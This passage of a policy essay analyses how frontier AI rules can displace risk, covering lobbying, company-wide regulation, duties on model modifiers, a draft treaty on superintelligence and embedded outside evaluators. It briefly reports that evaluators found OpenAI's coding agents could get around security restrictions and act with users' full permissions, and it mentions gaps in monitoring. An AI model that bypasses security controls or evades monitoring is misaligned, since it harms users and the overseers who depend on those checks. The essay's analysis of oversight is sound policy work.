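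In Europe, the heads of more than 40 companies asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause in the AI Act. Many of these companies were manufacturers and other users of AI, not frontier developers. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to start in August 2026, and the change became law in July 2026. The duties on general-purpose models, which matter more for the largest risks, kept their original starting date.

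### Companies that asked for binding rules

Parts of the same industry supported regulation in 2026. OpenAI, for example, asked California to strengthen SB 53. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed federal legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. The risk assessments would include models that companies use internally, a channel that state laws largely leave unconstrained.

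Amodei also opposes broad pre-emption. Mowshowitz quotes him arguing that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause.

This follows from the argument Anthropic gave for dropping its pause. A company that expects to lose ground if it alone holds back has good reason to want rules that bind everyone. It would also gain commercially if rivals had to pay for precautions it already takes. Both motives lead to the same proposals, so one can't tell from the proposals which motive is stronger. Mowshowitz welcomes most of them but suspects that an unwilling company could game a requirement to publish risk reports without much difficulty.

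Karnofsky observes that legislators find it much easier to require what developers already do than what nobody does yet. If so, a company that weakens its voluntary commitments may also weaken later laws, even if it lobbies for strong ones.

### What the rules caused

The campaign against Bores is the clearest political response to a constraint, because Leading the Future chose him for his role in the RAISE Act. The network's total budget is harder to attribute to constraints, because some of the money would have gone into politics even if no state had passed a frontier AI law. AI companies and their investors had much more money in 2025 than a few years earlier, and the cryptocurrency industry had recently spent heavily on elections in the same way.

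The New York amendments pass part of the causal test, because companies lobbied against the original bill and the final version was weaker. But Hochul also wanted to match California's law, and she signed the bill within days of Trump's order against state regulation. In the EU, the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, and the Commission gave this as its main public reason for the delay. Lobbying probably contributed in both places, but there is no public evidence of how much.

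Support for stronger rules is also hard to attribute to the existing rules. OpenAI's request and Amodei's proposals both followed the incidents of summer 2026. Experience with a mild law may have made companies less afraid of another, but the incidents are a simpler explanation.

Political pressure of this kind differs from the seesaw effect because it acts on the constraint itself. If lobbying halves a law's effect, the law prevents half as much harm, but it does not necessarily cause any. The law would backfire only if the reaction to it left less protection than if the law had never existed. Federal pre-emption could do that if Congress overrode the states' present and future laws, put little in their place, and would not have acted without the states' example.

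## Ways to draft constraints so that less risk moves

Lawmakers can draft rules that leave developers fewer ways around them, though they can do little about developers' reasons for trying. Researchers and company executives have proposed several designs. Almost none has been in use long enough for anyone to measure its effects, so the case for each is mostly an argument about what companies would do.

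### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI law should cover large developers, whatever models they build. Their sample wording applies to any company that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The law could set duties for all the company's risky AI work, including training, internal use and the protection of technical secrets.

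A developer that still spent the money could not escape such a law by training a model just below a compute threshold or by running hundreds of small models together. Nobody would have to decide when a modified model becomes "new", as they must under the state laws. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regular reports on dangerous capabilities in any model the company is training, storing or using, with extra reports when the company makes a major decision that could add substantial risk.

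SB 53 already relies partly on a company-wide trigger, its revenue threshold, but such a trigger does little about internal use unless the duties also cover internal use. Revenue is also a worse test than spending for this purpose, because a company that kept every model in-house and lived on investors' money could spend billions and stay below the threshold.

The cost depends on the duties, which could range from simple disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face. A company would also have to apply them to a lot of harmless work. One objection is that a company could split its spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law can already treat related companies as one, and that such a split would be obvious with only five to ten frontier developers in the United States.

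Ball and Ramakrishnan are more concerned by the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well below the threshold, and they admit they have no very good answer to it. Strict duties on the largest developers could speed up this spread by sending customers and staff to a company that spends $900 million. A threshold based directly on dangerous capabilities would cover companies of any size, but they reject it for now, partly because it would give developers a reason not to look for those capabilities.

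### Sharing duties with those who modify models

A law on the original developer may achieve little if another company can undo its safeguards. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives the example of a developer that is barred from training on certain data and sets up a subsidiary to fine-tune the finished model on it. Fine-tuning can also add risk by accident, since even harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. Companies that modify a model can also make it much more capable at little expense. In one study the paper cites, most of the cheap techniques tested improved results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

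Placing duties on everyone who modifies a model would cover a huge number of organisations. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 customers in early 2023 to 18,000 by the end of that year. Many modifiers are small and know little about how the original developer trained the model, so they might miss a risk even if they looked for it. Placing all the duties on the original developer avoids these problems, but gives that developer a reason to forbid modifications altogether, which would also protect it from competition. A developer that has published the model's parameters can't control modifications anyway.

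Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both original developers and modifiers, and a legal duty on original developers to plan for likely modifications. If modified models still cause enough harm, some modifiers would have to register and show that they had kept the risk acceptable. This would apply only to companies that change a regulated model and either knowingly alter its safeguards significantly or have other reasons to think the result could be unacceptably dangerous.

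This would catch some cases that the EU's threshold of one-third of the original compute misses, because removing safeguards takes very little compute. It also fits the finding of Laufer and colleagues that floors on both firms can raise safety where a floor on one might lower it. The weak point is the phrase "reasons to think", because a company that never tests its modified model has fewer reasons to think it dangerous. Williams and colleagues partly address this by letting regulators name outward signs, such as a warning from the original developer. Criminals won't register, but the duty would let a regulator act against them directly.

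The size of the problem is unclear, because Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of a modification causing concrete harm. They think this may be because causation is hard to prove.

### Limiting several inputs together

The most ambitious proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that regards superintelligence, or AI far more capable than humans, as a threat to human survival. MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the estimated total for GPT-4, and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Governments would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. The treaty would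 also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

The limits on research address the form of displacement that critics blame on the chip controls, in which developers search for methods that need less computation. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to a third every year. After three years, a training run at the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, which is more than GPT-4 took. Much of that progress would have happened without a treaty, but the limit on computation would make each improvement more valuable.

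The ban would be very restrictive, because developers could no longer train models that were ordinary in 2023 and governments would have to monitor what researchers work on. Research is probably the hardest part to verify, since a new training method is much easier to hide than a large data centre. If the ban drove even a small amount of research into secret laboratories, that could be dangerous, because nobody outside would know about it. The MIRI team accepts that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

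The federal law that Amodei outlined in November 2026 is a much milder way to constrain several channels at once, including training and internal use. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* reports that the law would let the government block unsafe models. The law might also impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself.

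Such a wait limits internal use directly, but a company could keep using its previous model for the same work in the meantime. The rule would therefore slow research only by the difference between the two models, which is small if the company upgrades often. Some critics want much more, including Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, who have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

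Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports a narrower suggestion from Elon Musk, who thinks research is unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would leave internal use unrestricted, with the most capable models available only to their developers.

### Promises that depend on competitors

A company that fears falling behind if it takes a precaution alone could promise to take it once named competitors promise the same. This is the reverse of the competitor clauses in company policies.

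Suppose a precaution costs a developer 10 and benefits each of two developers by 6, whichever of them takes it. A developer that acts alone loses 4, so neither will go first. If both act, each gains 2. Either can safely sign a promise to take the precaution that takes effect only if the other signs too, because the worst outcome is that nothing changes.

Treaties often take effect only after enough countries have joined. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required at least eleven members representing two-thirds of world consumption. It also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a factory gained less by moving there. The main drawback is that countries that don't join can delay the treaty for everyone. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named countries, and it still isn't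 in force because several haven't ratified it. A lower requirement would have let it start sooner but left more countries unbound by it.

The AI industry's closest example began when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, unconditionally committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. He also asked governments to make other developers match this commitment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon said his company would give evaluators the same access, and it signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of Altman's pledge.

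If Anthropic's promise had depended on a rival matching it, someone would have had to decide whether OpenAI's programme counted as a match. A company that regretted its promise could always say that its rival's programme didn't count. Competitors that agree to slow down together may also break competition law, and Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

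### Evaluators inside the company

A legislature will probably never write a rule for every channel, but evaluators inside a company could at least notice when risky activity moves to one that no rule covers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for problems that arise while the company is training it or using it internally. Much also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion, since it is one of the four organisations OpenAI later chose.

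Amodei compares the idea to bank regulation, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The arrangements so far are voluntary, and their terms differ a lot.

| Arrangement in 2026 | Evaluators | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pilot, July–August | One researcher each from METR and Redwood Research | Escorted on site, using OpenAI's devices | Broad public summary of a 61-page report; could not disclose OpenAI's redactions |
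| Anthropic, since October | Six METR employees | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto on findings; METR may publicly dispute redactions |
| OpenAI, since November | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce | Narrow topics; no access to internal messages | Public reports planned |

The pilot was useful despite its restrictions. Besides the monitoring gap, the evaluators found a way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

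METR has much wider access at Anthropic, roughly the same as the company's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared revealing trade secrets. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs approval before it publishes.

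METR will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That focus could repeat the gap in OpenAI's own monitoring before July, since the attack on Hugging Face came from an evaluation. A narrow assignment could also displace risk if a company moved its riskier experiments to projects the evaluators didn't cover.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that talking to staff helps outsiders find what they have missed. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships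 as the industry develops standards.

The main objection is that evaluators chosen by the companies they assess may not be independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic is paying Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, to be one of its evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators opposed such commercial ties. A law could let a regulator appoint the evaluators and bill the developer, which would also stop the developer from ending the arrangement after a critical report.

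### A strict rule on one channel or a milder rule on two

Wider coverage usually meets more opposition, so a regulator may have to accept weaker duties to get it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on d and h. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit of internal use does 1.5 times as much harm as a unit of public release. A strict rule would remove 80 units of release and leave internal use unrestricted. A milder rule would remove 15 units of release and 10 of internal use, and prevent either from growing back.

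Strict rule: −80 + 80 × d × 1.5 = −80 + 120d

Milder rule: −15 − 10 × 1.5 = −30

| d from release to internal use | Change in harm, strict rule | Change in harm, milder rule | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −56 | −30 | Strict |
| 0.4 | −32 | −30 | Strict, barely |
| 0.6 | −8 | −30 | Milder |
| 0.8 | +16 | −30 | Milder |

The milder rule is better once d exceeds about 0.42. In the studies of factories whose owners could produce elsewhere, d ranged from about 0.4 to 1, which would favour the milder rule here. For the age checks on adult websites, d was about 0.2 to 0.3, which would favour the strict one. The threshold also depends on h, rising to 0.69 if internal use is only as harmful as release and falling to 0.15 if it is three times as harmful.

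The milder rule can displace risk too. If 10 of the 25 units it removes moved to companies outside the law and did 1.5 times as much harm there, the rule would reduce harm by only 10. A strict rule would probably lose some of its benefit in the same way, so a regulator has to consider which companies a rule covers as well as which channels.

### The case against broad coverage

A broad rule can create burdens that far outweigh the displacement it prevents. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, which would have required impact assessments for AI used in many kinds of decision. They think an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement. A regulator with few technical experts would have had to read thousands of these assessments.

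Broad duties can also concentrate the market. If compliance costs $1 million a year whatever a company's size, it takes 0.2 per cent of a $500 million revenue and 20 per cent of a $5 million one. Some small companies would close or sell to larger ones, which would then have more influence over the next law. Exempting small companies solves this problem but makes them an unconstrained channel again.

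More detailed rules also tend to become outdated. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's compute threshold. A rule that covers several channels needs a threshold or other definition for each, and these can go out of date at different times. If states define the same term differently, a model could also be covered in one state and exempt in another.

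### Starting with a partial rule

These drawbacks are a reason to start with a narrow rule and widen it once there is evidence of displacement. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard as a sensible intermediate step a mixed design that uses a model's training compute to decide which developers the law covers but applies duties to the whole company. Williams and colleagues also prefer a narrow start with room to expand.

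The Montreal Protocol developed in this way. At first it limited only eight chemicals, and later amendments added many more. Manufacturers replaced some of the banned chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate, so in 2016 the members agreed to reduce those as well. The partial rule displaced harm and created the institution that later dealt with that harm, though this took almost thirty years.

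Whether to start with a partial rule therefore depends partly on how likely legislators are to extend it. With a d of 0.8, the strict rule above increases harm by 16 a year. If legislators extended it after one year to keep internal use at its original level, it would reduce harm by 80 a year from then on. Over five years, harm would fall by 304 with the extension and rise by 80 without it, while the milder rule would reduce it by 150. The strict rule has the lower expected harm only if the chance of an extension is above about 60 per cent.

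Legislators are more likely to close a gap that appears later if they require developers to report figures on internal use from the start, so that they can see any displacement, and set a date to review the rule. Federal pre-emption could make this less likely, because if Congress barred the states from adding duties, only Congress could close the gap.
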